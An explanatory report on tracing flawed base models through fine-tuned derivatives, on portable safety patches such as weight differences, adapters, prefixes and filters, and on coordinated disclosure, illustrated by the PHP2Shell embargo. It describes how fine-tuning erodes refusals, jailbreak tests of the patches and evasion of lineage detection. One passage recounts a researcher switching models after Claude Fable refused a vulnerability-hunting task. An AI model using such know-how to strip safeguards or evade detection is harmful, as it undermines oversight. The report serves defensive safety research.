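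Distillation means training a new model on another model's outputs. If the new model starts from its own random weights, the weight-based test is designed to treat it as independent, even though it may have learned the flaw from the older model's answers. Comparing outputs might reveal the connection, but it could equally flag two models that merely learned from similar data.

Heavy retraining affects the output-based test more. The weight-based test could still identify Llemma's origin after 750 billion tokens of extra training, whereas Nikolić and colleagues expect their output-based test to miss models whose behaviour has changed a great deal. They also assume that the model's maker isn't trying to evade detection. Someone who knew the method could add noise to the model's answers.

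Outsiders cannot test a private copy that runs only inside a company, but the developer can publish a tool for owners to test their own copies. Nikolić and colleagues suggest a similar use within large organisations, where an audit may find a problem in one model and the security team then has to find out which other teams built on it.

### Testing for the flaw itself

Even with a complete family tree, each derivative needs to be tested for the flaw, because fine-tuning can remove it, weaken it or make it worse. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) found that one public fine-tune of a small Llama model handled harmful requests better than Meta's own chat version, while others did much worse.

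If the flaw is in the model's behaviour, the tester sends prompts that trigger it in the base model and checks the replies. The tester needs several prompts, because a derivative may refuse one wording and comply with another. Even a long series of safe replies shows only that those prompts did not trigger the flaw. An owner who finds the corrected version of Log4j on a server can be much more certain that the flaw is gone.

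Flaws outside the weights are easier to check for. If the fault is in a chat template, the tester can compare the template in each file with the faulty one. This check is useful whatever the model's ancestry, because the maker of a derivative may have replaced the template and the maker of an unrelated model may have copied it.

The developer can use lineage to decide which models to test first, but should also test models outside the family. Distilled models and models trained on the same data may have the flaw too.

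### Bills of materials for models

Better records would make much of this detective work unnecessary. An AI bill of materials is the equivalent of an SBOM for a model, recording details such as its parent, training data and licence. CycloneDX and SPDX, two standard SBOM formats, have begun to include AI-specific information.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examined how much of this information makers already provide. It covered the 97,940 models on Hugging Face with more than 100 downloads, using a free tool that compiles a bill of materials from each model's public page. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and the highest was 69. Every model had a name and version details, but only 39% had information about datasets and 10% had an assessment of safety risks. Almost all had a description, but only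 211 of the descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

The tool may be partly to blame. Several fields, including intended use, were empty for every model, which suggests that it did not extract them. More importantly for tracing a flaw, none of the fields Erfan and colleagues counted gives the parent model, so a bill of materials could score well and still be useless to a developer looking for derivatives. The study also does not show how many makers publish such records, since the researchers generated all of them.

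Even a complete record may be false, so several research projects use signed records. AIBoMGen, for example, creates the record while the model is training, calculates cryptographic hashes and signs the result so that anyone can detect later changes. If such records included the hash of the parent's weights, a developer could search for the flawed model's hash and find its direct derivatives, whatever their names. A signature alone doesn't prove that the original entry was true, so the Atlas and Laminator projects use secure hardware to verify parts of the process.

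None of this helps with the millions of models already published without such records, and a maker who wants to conceal a model's origin can leave the record out. Other makers are also unlikely to add one voluntarily if it takes extra work, given that three-quarters of repositories lack even the one-line `base_model` entry. Automatic records are more promising. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found that about 30% of derivatives had cards with phrases such as "automatically generated", apparently because training software had written them. The same software has to load the parent's weights before fine-tuning them, so it could record their hash without any work from the maker.

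## Building a safety fix for models their owners have changed

Suppose a developer has traced several hundred derivatives of a flawed base model, and tests show that most have the flaw. The developer trains and publishes a corrected base model. The derivatives behave as before, because their makers built them on the old weights.

### Why retraining every derivative is costly

To repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected base model, each owner needs the original training data and settings, enough computing power, and time to test the result. Many owners never had the data because they downloaded the derivative from somebody else, and the model card may not describe it. Han and Takahashi gathered 2,688 fine-tunes and adapters made from four popular small models. Of these, 1,298 had cards that mentioned fine-tuning or safety in recognisable terms, and an AI judge found that only 362 of those cards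 documented the training dataset.

The computing also adds up across owners. Arif and colleagues put one round of safety training for a model with 7 billion parameters at about 96 GPU-hours, or a day on four graphics processors (GPUs). An owner's own fine-tuning may take more or less. At this rate, a hobbyist with one GPU would wait four days, and a hundred owners would together use 9,600 GPU-hours on the same fix.

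The owner of a model built on another derivative has to wait for that derivative to be fixed first, much as Java packages had to wait for the packages they depended on during Log4Shell. In IBM's Granite family, most owners could not start until the makers of just two fine-tunes had finished. An owner who does all this may still lose part of the fix, because fine-tuning weakens safety training.

### How harmless training data weakens refusals

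Researchers have known about this effect since 2023. *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (Bhardwaj, Do and Poria, 2024) recounts how two teams made ChatGPT unsafe by using its own fine-tuning service to train it on about 100 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues then found that common, harmless datasets also made models less safe.

Fine-tuning on harmless examples can severely weaken a model's refusals. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned models that had refused almevery harmful request on 100 such examples. Afterwards, some complied with up to 85.7% of harmful requests. A similar model that had learned to answer science questions lost only about 10% of its accuracy after the same fine-tuning.

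Researchers had earlier blamed the damage on a few unusual training examples that conflict with the safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by comparing the examples that conflicted most, those that conflicted least, and a random selection. All three sets did comparable damage, so removing the unusual examples would not have protected the model.

The researchers' own explanation is that a model learns about harmful subjects during its initial training, and safety training mainly connects recognising a harmful request to refusing it. To test how fragile this connection is, they used the Fisher information matrix, which estimates how much small changes to the weights alter a model's answers. Its largest eigenvalue gives the effect in the most sensitive direction. After 100 harmless examples, this value rose 11.2 times for refusals in part of the final layer, but only 1.2 times for science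 answers. The researchers also examined which answer the model favoured at each layer. In the damaged model, the signal for refusing still grew through the later layers, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended up stronger.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) gives a different explanation. Training on an unrelated task, such as maths problems, may not change the safety-related weights at first, but the curvature of the training problem gradually shifts the updates towards them. Under either explanation, owners can't avoid the damage just by keeping harmful text out of their data.

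If the damaged model still recognises harmful requests, a small correction might make it refuse them again. Guo and colleagues found that a few safety examples could restore refusals, and that a fixed refusal-style prefix cut successful attacks by half without changing any weights. These results give some reason to hope that a developer could make one portable fix for owners to add to models they have already changed.

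### Adding a weight difference

The simplest portable fix is a subtraction. The developer takes two versions of the base model, one safer than the other, and publishes the difference between their weights. The owner then calculates

new = fine-tuned + *k* × (safer − less safe)

where *k* sets the strength of the correction.

Imagine a model with only three weights. One mainly controls refusals, one helps with the owner's task of summarising contracts, and one affects both. The safe base model has the weights (5, 1, 2) and a less safe copy has (1, 1, 4), so the difference is (4, 0, −2). Fine-tuning on contracts has turned the owner's model into (3, 6, 4), which is better at contracts but refuses less. The owner can now choose *k*:

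| *k* | Refusal weight | Contract weight | Shared weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 2 |

At *k* = 0.5, the refusal weight returns to its original value of 5, but the shared weight loses half of what it gained from the contracts. At *k* = 1, the shared weight loses the whole gain, and the refusal weight overshoots 5, so the model may refuse harmless requests. Another owner, whose fine-tuning had lowered the refusal weight to 1, would need *k* = 1 to get back to 5, so the developer can't recommend one value that suits both owners. Real models have billions of weights, many of which serve several purposes.

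Bhardwaj and colleagues introduced this method for safety and called it RESTA. It builds on task arithmetic, an earlier technique for adding or removing a model's skills by adding or subtracting weights. They made the less safe copy by training Meta's Llama 2 on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers. They didn't use the base model from before safety training because that training usually makes a model more helpful as well, so the difference in weights would reflect both helpfulness and safety.

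They then fine-tuned Llama 2 on five datasets covering instructions in three languages, programming and maths, and applied the difference with *k* = 0.5. Across three existing safety tests, the average share of harmful answers fell from 9.2% to 1.5% when fine-tuning had changed all the weights, and from 18.6% to 5.1% when it had trained only an adapter. The models kept most of their performance on the tasks they were fine-tuned for.

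Later tests by other teams were less favorable. *TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) varied RESTA's strength on two fine-tuned models, one trained on harmful answers and one on harmless summaries of conversations. Increasing the strength raised the first model's share of safe answers from 10.5% to 74.4%, but the same setting cut the second model's accuracy from 50.4% to 6.3%. The two owners in the toy example faced the same problem. Han and Takahashi kept the strength *k* at 0.5 and tried RESTA on eight public relatives of a small Llama model. The average safety score rose moderately, by 5.9 points out of 100, and general knowledge fell by only 0.5.

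The owner needs the derivative's full weights and a copy of the difference, but no training data. Adding the difference to the weights took under seven seconds in Li and colleagues' tests on data-centre hardware. Downloading it is a bigger burden, since an uncompressed difference is as large as the model, about 13 gigabytes for 7 billion parameters. The derivative also has to come from the same base model and keep its structure, or the values in the difference won't correspond to its weights.

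### Corrections calculated for each derivative

Since no single strength suits every owner, some researchers calculate a correction from each owner's changes. *Safe LoRA* (2024) and a later method, Safe Delta, compare fine-tuning's changes to the weights with the direction of the safety training, then suppress the parts that seem to endanger safety. *LSSF* (2026), which is closer to RESTA, reduces the safety difference to a few dominant components and adds them to the fine-tuned model.

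These methods require more from the owner, who needs the original base model as well as the derivative to work out what fine-tuning changed. Li and colleagues found that the calculation took only about two minutes per model for Safe LoRA and 27 seconds for Safe Delta.

Loss of usefulness is the greater worry. When Li and colleagues trained a Llama model on a mixture of maths problems and harmful answers, Safe Delta raised the model's share of safe answers from 12% to 98% but cut its maths accuracy from 40% to 2%. Safe LoRA cut the accuracy of a similar summarising model from 47% to 8%. An owner who tested only for safety after applying Safe Delta would have missed the loss of maths accuracy.

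### One adapter for a whole family

Li and colleagues' own method, TRACE, again uses one fix per base model, but the fix takes more work to make. The fix is a low-rank adapter, which stores a change to a large table of weights as the product of two thin tables. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 64, the adapter needs two tables of 4,096 by 64, or about 524,000 numbers in total, one thirty-second as many.

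The developer doesn't know what owners will do to the model, so TRACE imitates them during training:

1. The developer trains a copy of the base model briefly on a mixture of harmful and ordinary examples, which makes it a little less safe.
2. The developer freezes this copy and trains the adapter to make it refuse harmful requests while still answering ordinary ones.
3. The developer repeats both steps many times. The copy gets steadily less safe, and the same adapter has to keep correcting it.

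Li and colleagues tested the result on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. They fine-tuned each on three harmful datasets of 100 to 1,000 examples, producing six models that gave safe answers to between 2% and 18% of harmful questions. With the adapter, all six gave safe answers 100% of the time. On the hardest dataset, the best rival method reached 23% for Llama and 38% for Qwen. When the training data mixed harmful examples with a useful task, the patched models gave safe answers at least 94% of the time, and their accuracy on the task stayed within 1.7 points of the unpatched models' accuracy.

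Imitating the owners seems to have made the difference. An adapter trained only on the untouched base model reached 16% safety, and one trained only on the final, most damaged copy reached 9%. When the researchers left the ordinary examples out of either step, the patched model just repeated the same few tokens.

Training the adapter took about 21 minutes on the researchers' hardware, and adding it to a derivative took less than half a second. An owner needs the derivative's weights but no data or further training.

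The set-up helps explain why TRACE's scores look almost too good. Li and colleagues taught the adapter to refuse with one fixed sentence, and they tested it on questions that were plainly harmful or plainly harmless. They leave ambiguous requests to future work, so a nurse asking about a fatal dose might get the same refusal as a poisoner. They also designed TRACE for a company that fine-tunes models for customers and keeps the weights and the adapter private. The developer of an open-weight model would have to publish the adapter and persuade each owner to use it.

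### An adapter tested on public derivatives

Han and Takahashi's Safety Direction Adapter needs no training. They ran about 6,000 harmful and harmless prompts through the safety-trained base model and recorded each layer's internal activity just before the model began to answer. Subtracting the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones gives a direction, *v*, which they scaled to length 1. They then changed certain weights *W* in each layer by

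Δ*W* = λ*v*(*v*ᵀ*W*)

The part in brackets gives how much of the layer's output lies along *v*, and the patch adds a fraction λ of that to the output. For the small models λ was 0.2, so the patch would increase an output's 10 units along *v* to 12 and leave every other direction unchanged. Finding the directions took one or two minutes on a single GPU.

They tried the adapter on 20 public models from Hugging Face, comprising 19 derivatives and one base model from before its instruction training. This is the closest any of these studies came to what a developer would face after a real flaw. The table gives the average change in score, out of 100, where higher is always better:

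| Base model (models tested) | Refusing harmful requests | Refusing cyber misuse | Accepting harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B (8) | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B (4) | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (4) | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3.5 27B (4) | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |

The smallest Llama models ended up with a higher average safety score than Meta's own chat version, 59.3 compared with 55.8. But every family became worse at accepting harmless requests, and the larger models declined the most. Averaged over all four columns, the smallest models gained 2.3 points and Llama 3.1 8B gained 0.6, while Qwen3.5 27B lost 0.4. Seven of the 20 models became worse overall.

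An owner could not have guessed which models these would be. Han and Takahashi measured how far fine-tuning had shifted each model's refusal direction, but the size of the shift did not predict whether the adapter would help. Safety notes on the model cards were a poor guide too. They recommend testing each model with and without the adapter before any high-stakes release, which makes a ready-made patch somewhat less convenient.

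The choice of prompts caused part of the problem. One Llama derivative lost 1.8 points overall with the standard adapter. When the researchers replaced the harmless prompts with ordinary instructions and recalculated the direction, the model gained 0.5 points. A developer with time to test a real patch on several derivatives first could probably improve it in the same way.

The adapter works only within a model family. The directions for Llama and Qwen had a cosine similarity of about −0.05, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Even within a family, the patch may not fit completely. The maker of one Qwen derivative had pruned parts of the model, which left some tables with different shapes, so the researchers could apply only part of the patch.

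### A learned prefix

The numerical prefix that Arif and colleagues place before the user's prompt takes up the space of 50 tokens. For Llama 2 7B, it contains about 200,000 numbers in a 4.7-megabyte file.

To train the prefix, the developer needs answers from a safer model but not its weights, and the safer model can belong to a different family. In the first round of training, the prefix learns to make the flawed model imitate the safer model's answers. In the second, it learns from pairs of answers to prefer the safer model's over the flawed model's. Both rounds were necessary. The first alone produced fluent text but hardly improved safety, and the second alone made the text less toxic but much less fluent. Training took 1.7 GPU-hours, compared with 96 for full safety training.

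Arif and colleagues gave Llama 2 prompts that tend to provoke abusive text and sampled 25 replies to each. Without the prefix, 99.2% of the prompts produced at least one toxic reply. The prefix reduced that share to 12.5%, while a written instruction to generate safe responses reduced it only to 83.1%. In a separate test with three other models, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from about 70% to zero.

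These zeros should be treated with some caution. The researchers used the same classifier, Llama Guard 3, to select the training pairs and to grade the results, so the prefix may have learned to produce answers that this classifier rates as safe, whether or not they are. The patched models also have the same fluency scores, to four decimal places, as the safer models they imitated, although the sample answers differ slightly.

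The loss in usefulness varied by model. Llama 3 8B's score on a broad knowledge test went from 66.0% to 65.9%, but the multilingual model Aya-23's dropped from 49.4% to 44.0%. On questions about computer security, Aya-23 dropped from 66% to 52%. The prefix slowed Llama 2 down by 2.5%, compared with 24% for an adapter trained on the same data.

An owner needs no training data, only the prefix file and software that can pass both numbers and text to the model. Nobody has established whether one prefix works across a model family. Arif and colleagues trained a separate prefix for each model and never tried one on a derivative. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves the size of the model's inputs unchanged, so the file should load. The refusal-style prefix that Guo and colleagues tried on damaged models is also encouraging. But a developer would have to test a prefix on derivatives before sending it to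 hundreds of owners.

Adding later fixes is also difficult. Each new Log4j release included the earlier fixes, but prefixes are harder to combine. Arif and colleagues trained one prefix against toxic text and another against gender bias. With the first alone, 43% of test prompts produced a toxic reply, but averaging the two brought that figure back to 100%. The best alternative was to train the existing prefix further on the new problem while mixing in old examples, but the figure still rose to 58%, and to 85% after a third problem was added. The developer would probably have to retrain the prefix on all known flaws each time and send out a complete replacement.

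### An outside filter

A filter is a separate program, often a small language model, that reads each request before it reaches the main model and each reply before it reaches the user. If it classifies either as harmful, it blocks the message or replaces it with a refusal. Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard are two such models.

A filter doesn't have to match the base model. It works the same way for a fine-tune, a merge, a quantised copy or a model of unknown origin. The owner needs neither the weights nor any training data, so a filter is the only one of these fixes that a company could use with a model it rents from somebody else. However, it needs extra computing power. Llama Guard 3 has 8 billion parameters, so running it beside a model of the same size and precision roughly doubles the memory required, and each check adds a delay.

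A filter also blocks some harmless messages and misses some harmful ones. If it blocked 1% of harmless messages, a service that receives 100,000 of them a day would turn away 1,000. Li and colleagues used Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard to grade their experiments, and considered this grading fairly easy because the questions were designed to be harmful. Real conversations are harder to classify. The three general-purpose models that Han and Takahashi used as judges all agreed on only 22.4% of answers. A specialised filter should do better, but none of these studies measured how well one works as a fix for a flawed model.

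Filters can inherit flaws too. One of the derivatives in Han and Takahashi's collection was Nvidia's Nemotron Safety Guard, a content filter made from Llama 3.1 8B. If the flaw were in Llama 3.1, an owner who relied on this filter might have it in both their model and the filter.

Like Vercel's firewall rules against the React flaw, a filter is most useful for the first few days, while the developer prepares something better.

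### How close the tests come to real conditions

Bhardwaj et al. and Li et al. fine-tuned their own models, so they knew the data, the settings and the exact starting point. Only Han and Takahashi used models that other people had fine-tuned, and they chose them partly for their good documentation. Most such models are poorly documented and could respond differently to a fix.

The 20 public models include no merged or quantised copies. Makers of quantised copies can patch the full-precision version and convert it again. Arif and colleagues also trained prefixes directly on three models quantised to 4 bits, which suggests that a prefix can work on a compressed model if it is trained on that model. Going by the arithmetic, a weight difference should still fit the average of two fine-tunes of the same base model. But if somebody averages a patched fine-tune with an unpatched one, only half of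 the correction survives, and the merged model may well have the flaw again.

Researchers have done little to test whether patches resist determined users. Arif and colleagues tried three kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. All three succeeded every time against the unpatched models and never against the patched ones. However, one attack was limited to five queries, and another was a simplified version of a stronger method. Han and Takahashi used fixed lists of prompts, and neither they nor Li and colleagues tested attackers who adapt to the patch.

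The checks for new faults were uneven. Han and Takahashi measured excessive refusals and general ability alongside safety, which is how they found the losses in the larger models. Their measurements are noisy, and the safety gain for the small models could turn into a loss when they relied on one judge instead of the majority of three. Li and colleagues checked general knowledge, which fell by only 0.3 points, but did not check whether the model had begun to refuse harmless questions that sound alarming. A software maintainer can rerun a program's existing tests after a patch, but the owner of a fine-tuned model often has none and would have to write them.

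### Flaws that these patches have not been shown to remove

All of these experiments test whether a model refuses harmful requests, avoids abusive language or stops assuming that an engineer is a man. None of them shows a patch removing dangerous knowledge. Evidence from Guo and colleagues suggests that such knowledge stays in the model because safety training mainly affects how the model uses it. If the flaw is that a base model learned how to make a weapon, a patch may stop the model from giving instructions but will probably leave the knowledge in its weights.

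Han and Takahashi also exclude backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a secret trigger, and point to separate repair methods such as Patcher. Their experiments don't cover memorised personal data, false beliefs or insecure code written in reply to innocent requests either. A flaw in the program that loads the model needs an ordinary software patch instead.

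Owners can remove any of these fixes, and some won't want them at all. Publishing a fix may also help people weaken a model's safeguards. Han and Takahashi warn that the files behind their adapter could be used this way, and they plan to release the files in stages after a review for misuse.

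## Choosing who is told before a flaw is public

Developers who have a fix, or are working on one, must decide whom to tell about the flaw before it is public. Software projects usually practise coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the developers and publishes nothing until a fix is ready. An embargo is the period in which everyone who knows about the flaw agrees to keep it secret.

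During an embargo, the developers can disclose the flaw to organisations that need time to prepare. For example, a Linux distributor has to package the fix for its users, and a company that filters web traffic can write rules to block attacks. But any of these organisations could leak the secret, which would give attackers a head start on the owners who haven't been told.

### How the risk of a leak adds up

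If each organisation has a 1% chance of leaking, independently of the others, the secret survives with probability 0.99ⁿ, where *n* is the number of organisations. The table compares this with more careful organisations that each have a 0.1% chance of leaking:

| Organisations told | Secret survives (1% risk each) | Secret survives (0.1% risk each) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
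| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |

The risk of a leak also depends on how long each organisation has to keep the secret. Suppose each organisation has a 1% chance of leaking it per month. If the developers tell 100 organisations two months before publication, the chance that the flaw stays secret until then is 13%. If they tell ten organisations two months before and the other 90 only three days before, the chance is 75%.

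Real organisations are not equally careful, and one leak can set off others, but the calculation still helps in deciding whether to tell one more organisation. Adding an eleventh to a group of ten lowers the chance that the flaw stays secret from 90.4% to 89.5%. The added risk is probably worth taking for a company that can shield thousands of websites at once, as Vercel did after the React flaw, but not for a company that runs one online shop.

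### Two earlier embargoes

In early 2008, the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses. An attacker could make DNS servers give out false addresses and send people to, for example, a fake version of their bank's site. The flaw was in the system's design, so most DNS software had it. Sixteen people from the affected organisations met at Microsoft's headquarters in March to agree on a fix, and the software makers released it together on July 8. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate about the details until he gave a talk in August. On July 21, one of them published a largely correct guess, and a company that Kaminsky had briefed then posted the full explanation by mistake. Server owners therefore had only 13 days to install a fix that the makers had spent months preparing before the details became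 public.

The embargo on Meltdown and Spectre lasted longer. These processor flaws let a program read memory that should be off limits to it. Researchers reported them to Intel and other manufacturers in June 2017, and the companies planned to publish on January 9, 2018. But outsiders noticed unusual changes to Linux's public source code, and press reports led the companies to publish on January 3. They had kept the secret for seven months partly by telling few people. Intel had not told US cybersecurity officials. The officials and several smaller cloud providers learned about the flaws from the news, and the providers had to start preparing then.

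The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, publishes guidelines for flaws that affect several companies. It advises developers to build relationships with downstream companies before anything goes wrong, limit who sees the details, and plan for an early leak. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* likewise advises maintainers to prepare an embargo list in advance, naming the organisations to tell early.

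### Why PHP's fix took two years

The more serious of the two PHP2Shell flaws came from how PHP handled running out of memory. PHP limits how much memory each web request can use, to 128 megabytes by default. When a request exceeded the limit, PHP stopped what it was doing and went straight to its clean-up routine. If PHP was partway through building a piece of data, the routine treated the unfinished data as complete, which could corrupt the server's memory. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, explains that an attacker could choose when the failure happened by sending a specially constructed form, such as one with a huge number of headers. On a common type of server, this let the attacker run code before the website's own program had started.

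In 2024, a developer noticed the first signs of the problem while repairing something else that an outside audit had found. The security team drafted several fixes. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) describes one that would have broken existing programs, one that could have given attackers a new way to crash servers, and one that required changes to thousands of third-party extensions. These are add-ons to PHP, and PHP's developers have no authority over the people who write them. The PHP Foundation recalls that changing them all "seemed impossible to coordinate", so the developers faced the problem of many independent owners while they were still choosing a fix.

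The team also worked by consensus, its members feared shipping the wrong option, and no known attack forced them to choose. The Foundation later called the delay "a structural failure", and the team has begun to decide by majority.

On August 11, 2026, the security company Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day. Another security company, Wiz, found the problem on August 19 and could take over a server running WordPress two days later. In Wiz's timeline, which Willison (2026) reproduces, PHP acknowledged the report and began a coordinated fix only on September 21, but the Foundation maintains that the problem had been its security staff's top priority since August 11. Daubois dates the formal proposal of the fix to September 25 and the final version to October 18.

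With the fix, PHP no longer breaks off immediately when a request exceeds its limit. It records the error, finishes building the data and stops at the next safe point. Code throughout PHP relied on the old behaviour, so the developers changed 390 files. The best argument for having kept the flaw secret is that they could hardly have made these changes well in a few days with attackers already at work.

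Linux distributors and similar companies received the patch early so that their users could update as soon as the patch was public. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a coalition of maintainers, researchers and security providers, including Wiz and Cloudflare, that prepared protections before the announcement.

### How the secret came out

PHP's developers planned to publish on October 22 at 14:00 UTC. The embargo held until two days before that date, and then broke in several places:

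- **October 20, about 15:00 UTC:** The flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating online, with a wrong release time and a severity score of 10.0 instead of 9.2. The security company watchTowr publicly confirmed that the flaws were real.
- **19:30:** The PHP project announced that a release was coming and moved it forward by a day.
- **About 20:00:** Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working. It deleted the video, but copies spread and helped other people develop attack code.
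- **Early on October 21:** Chainguard, a company that supplies ready-to-run software packages, published versions containing the fix. Greig reports the Foundation's complaint that attackers could now study the fix while almost everyone else was still waiting for it.
- **14:00:** The PHP project released the corrected versions.

Each later leak revealed more than the first, which contained no technical details. The leak calculation treats organisations as independent, but here the first leak seems to have made the others more likely. Calif published its video shortly after the PHP project's early announcement, apparently believing the embargo was over.

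The PHP project waited another 23 hours after the first leak before publishing. According to Constantin, distributors were still packaging the fix, and an immediate release would have left many users with no easy way to update. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux to businesses, instead discloses a leaked flaw immediately so that customers know about the risk.

Owners spent those hours acting on rumours. The most common advice was to turn off an upload-progress setting, but Daubois notes that this helps only against one form of the second flaw. For the more serious flaw, the official advisory's first suggestion was to remove the memory limit, so that an attacker could no longer trigger the failure predictably. This looks unsafe, and Daubois found it in none of the outside write-ups. Some people did better with generic measures, such as blocking file uploads on sites that don't need them.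 Four hours before the release, Helme (2026), in *Responding to php2shell, CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619*, set out three steps that the web service Report URI had taken, so that other owners could copy them.

An embargo keeps accurate advice from owners as well as from attackers. Developers could reduce the harm by writing a short notice about workarounds in advance and publishing it as soon as an embargo breaks, even if the fix is not ready. But the workaround may give attackers a clue. In PHP's case, the advice to remove the memory limit would have shown them where to find the faulty code.

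### What attackers did with the PHP flaws

Some attackers may have known about the flaw before the leak. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports attempts to exploit it from October 17, three days before the catalogue numbers began circulating. Either somebody had leaked the flaw earlier or the attackers had found it themselves. Widespread attempts began shortly after the patches came out.

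The known damage was small. On the evening of October 21, Recorded Future's *PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026) found no reports confirming a break-in. Shriki, Dorfman and colleagues (2026) report in *PHP2Shell* that by October 27, Wiz's researchers had seen few attempted attacks and no successful ones, and knew of no public attack code that worked from start to finish against an arbitrary target.

These findings cover only what security companies can observe, such as their customers' systems and decoy servers, so a quiet intruder might not appear in them, as with Log4Shell. Shriki and colleagues also mention that partners had privately shown Wiz working exploits against a variety of targets, so skilled people could clearly use the flaws. The most visible harm was disruption, as companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on October 21.

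The embargo did not help owners of the oldest versions. *PHP2Shell* (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026) traces the flaws back to version 5.4, released in 2012, but the official fixes start at 8.2. Ten weeks of secrecy would have helped these owners only if a distributor or hosting company had used the time to write a backport for them.

### OpenAI's five stages

On the day of the release, OpenAI proposed a procedure for the next such flaw, based on its experience with PHP. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, sets out the five stages:

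1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, judge its impact, and build and test a fix. They also have advanced AI models look for ways around the fix and for similar flaws.
2. Organisations that need a head start hear about it. A distributor might write a backport, for example, and a security company might prepare firewall rules.
3. The group brings in governments. For PHP, these included several US agencies and international partners.
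4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After publication, the group issues guidance and keeps helping owners to install the fix.

Early access depends on whether an organisation protects others, how long it needs to prepare, and whether it can handle sensitive information. Cloudflare would do well on the first criterion because its filters protect many websites. A large bank might need weeks to test a fix but would mainly protect itself, and the bicycle shop would have little claim under any of the criteria. Maintainers make the final decision and are supposed to treat comparable organisations alike. Each recipient gets only the information its job requires, which might be a description of suspicious network traffic or, for a few, a working attack.

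The order of the stages fits the leak calculation because most recipients hold the secret only briefly. But those who join late usually receive the finished fix, and PHP's experience with Chainguard shows how much a leak at that point can reveal. Under OpenAI's plan, the group would reconsider the publication date if the flaw leaked, attackers began using it, a public patch revealed it, or slow progress on the fix put users at greater risk. The last condition could have helped with PHP in 2024, although the developers did not yet know how dangerous the flaw was.

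OpenAI has left some of the hardest questions open, asking maintainers and operators how long an embargo should last, how widely to give early notice, and how to fix versions that no longer receive updates. It also asked whether an owner who has lost administrative access to a system should be allowed to use the flaw to get in and patch it.

Smaller projects are looking for a simpler way to choose whom to tell. Developers of Wasmtime, a program that runs code in isolation, discussed replacing their public announcements of upcoming security releases with a private list. One developer suggested admitting anyone with a plausible production use (Bytecode Alliance, 2026). This would be fairer to small companies than choosing a few large ones, but the list could grow long, and an attacker could invent a plausible use to get in.

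### Whether secrecy still buys enough time

Embargoes depend on attackers not finding the flaw before the developers have fixed it. Valsorda, a former head of security for Google's Go programming language, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that this is no longer safe to assume. People who reported flaws privately used to offer developers rare insight and time to act on it. Both are less valuable now that anyone, including attackers, can have a language model look for flaws. Valsorda thinks maintainers should focus on working out which reports are real, fixing those flaws quickly, and preventing new ones.

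The discovery of the PHP flaw supports this argument. The flaw had been in PHP for more than a decade before three friendly groups found it within nine days, and Calif and Wiz both used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A hostile group might have found it too.

Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, worries that attackers need very little information to find a flaw. Willison recounts that after developers shared one patch publicly for discussion, someone was testing a website for the flaw within about ten minutes. Madhavapeddy also showed that AI agents could find a flaw from a slight hint. When Claude Fable refused the task, he switched to the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, which can run on anyone's hardware. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises the conclusion that projects need to patch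 and release much faster.

Telling only some people about a flaw is particularly awkward for open-source projects, which often write their fixes in public, as the Log4j developers did in 2021. Linux developers sometimes fix a flaw openly while telling only a closed list of engineers how serious it is. In one recent case, an outsider noticed such a fix, then worked out and published its purpose, which ended the embargo.

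The number of reports adds to the difficulty. The maintainer of the file-copying tool rclone received about 20 security reports in the project's first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. The year's total of published flaws in all software had passed 100,000 by November 13 (Hendrix and Faler, *Bugmageddon?*, 2026). Few volunteers can run dozens of embargoes at once. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates reports for several large open-source projects, considered giving up embargoes for any flaw that a researcher had found with a language model (quoted in the mailing-list discussion *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Tarreau, 2026).

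Red Hat defends the older practice in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (Fox, 2026), arguing that the speed of AI does not remove the need for a process based on human judgement and trust. As a distributor, Red Hat benefits from early notice, so it has an interest in keeping embargoes. Its customers benefit too, because they get a tested package on the day the flaw becomes public.

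Events after the PHP leak also partly support Red Hat. Despite Madhavapeddy's warning about hints, the Foundation found no working attack in the code people circulated on the evening of October 20. Six days after the release, when anyone could compare the old and new source code, Wiz still knew of no public attack that worked against any chosen target. Tzadik and colleagues explain that exploiting the flaws took an unusually complex series of steps. Secrecy about those steps evidently slowed most people, although attackers might catch up much faster with a simpler flaw.

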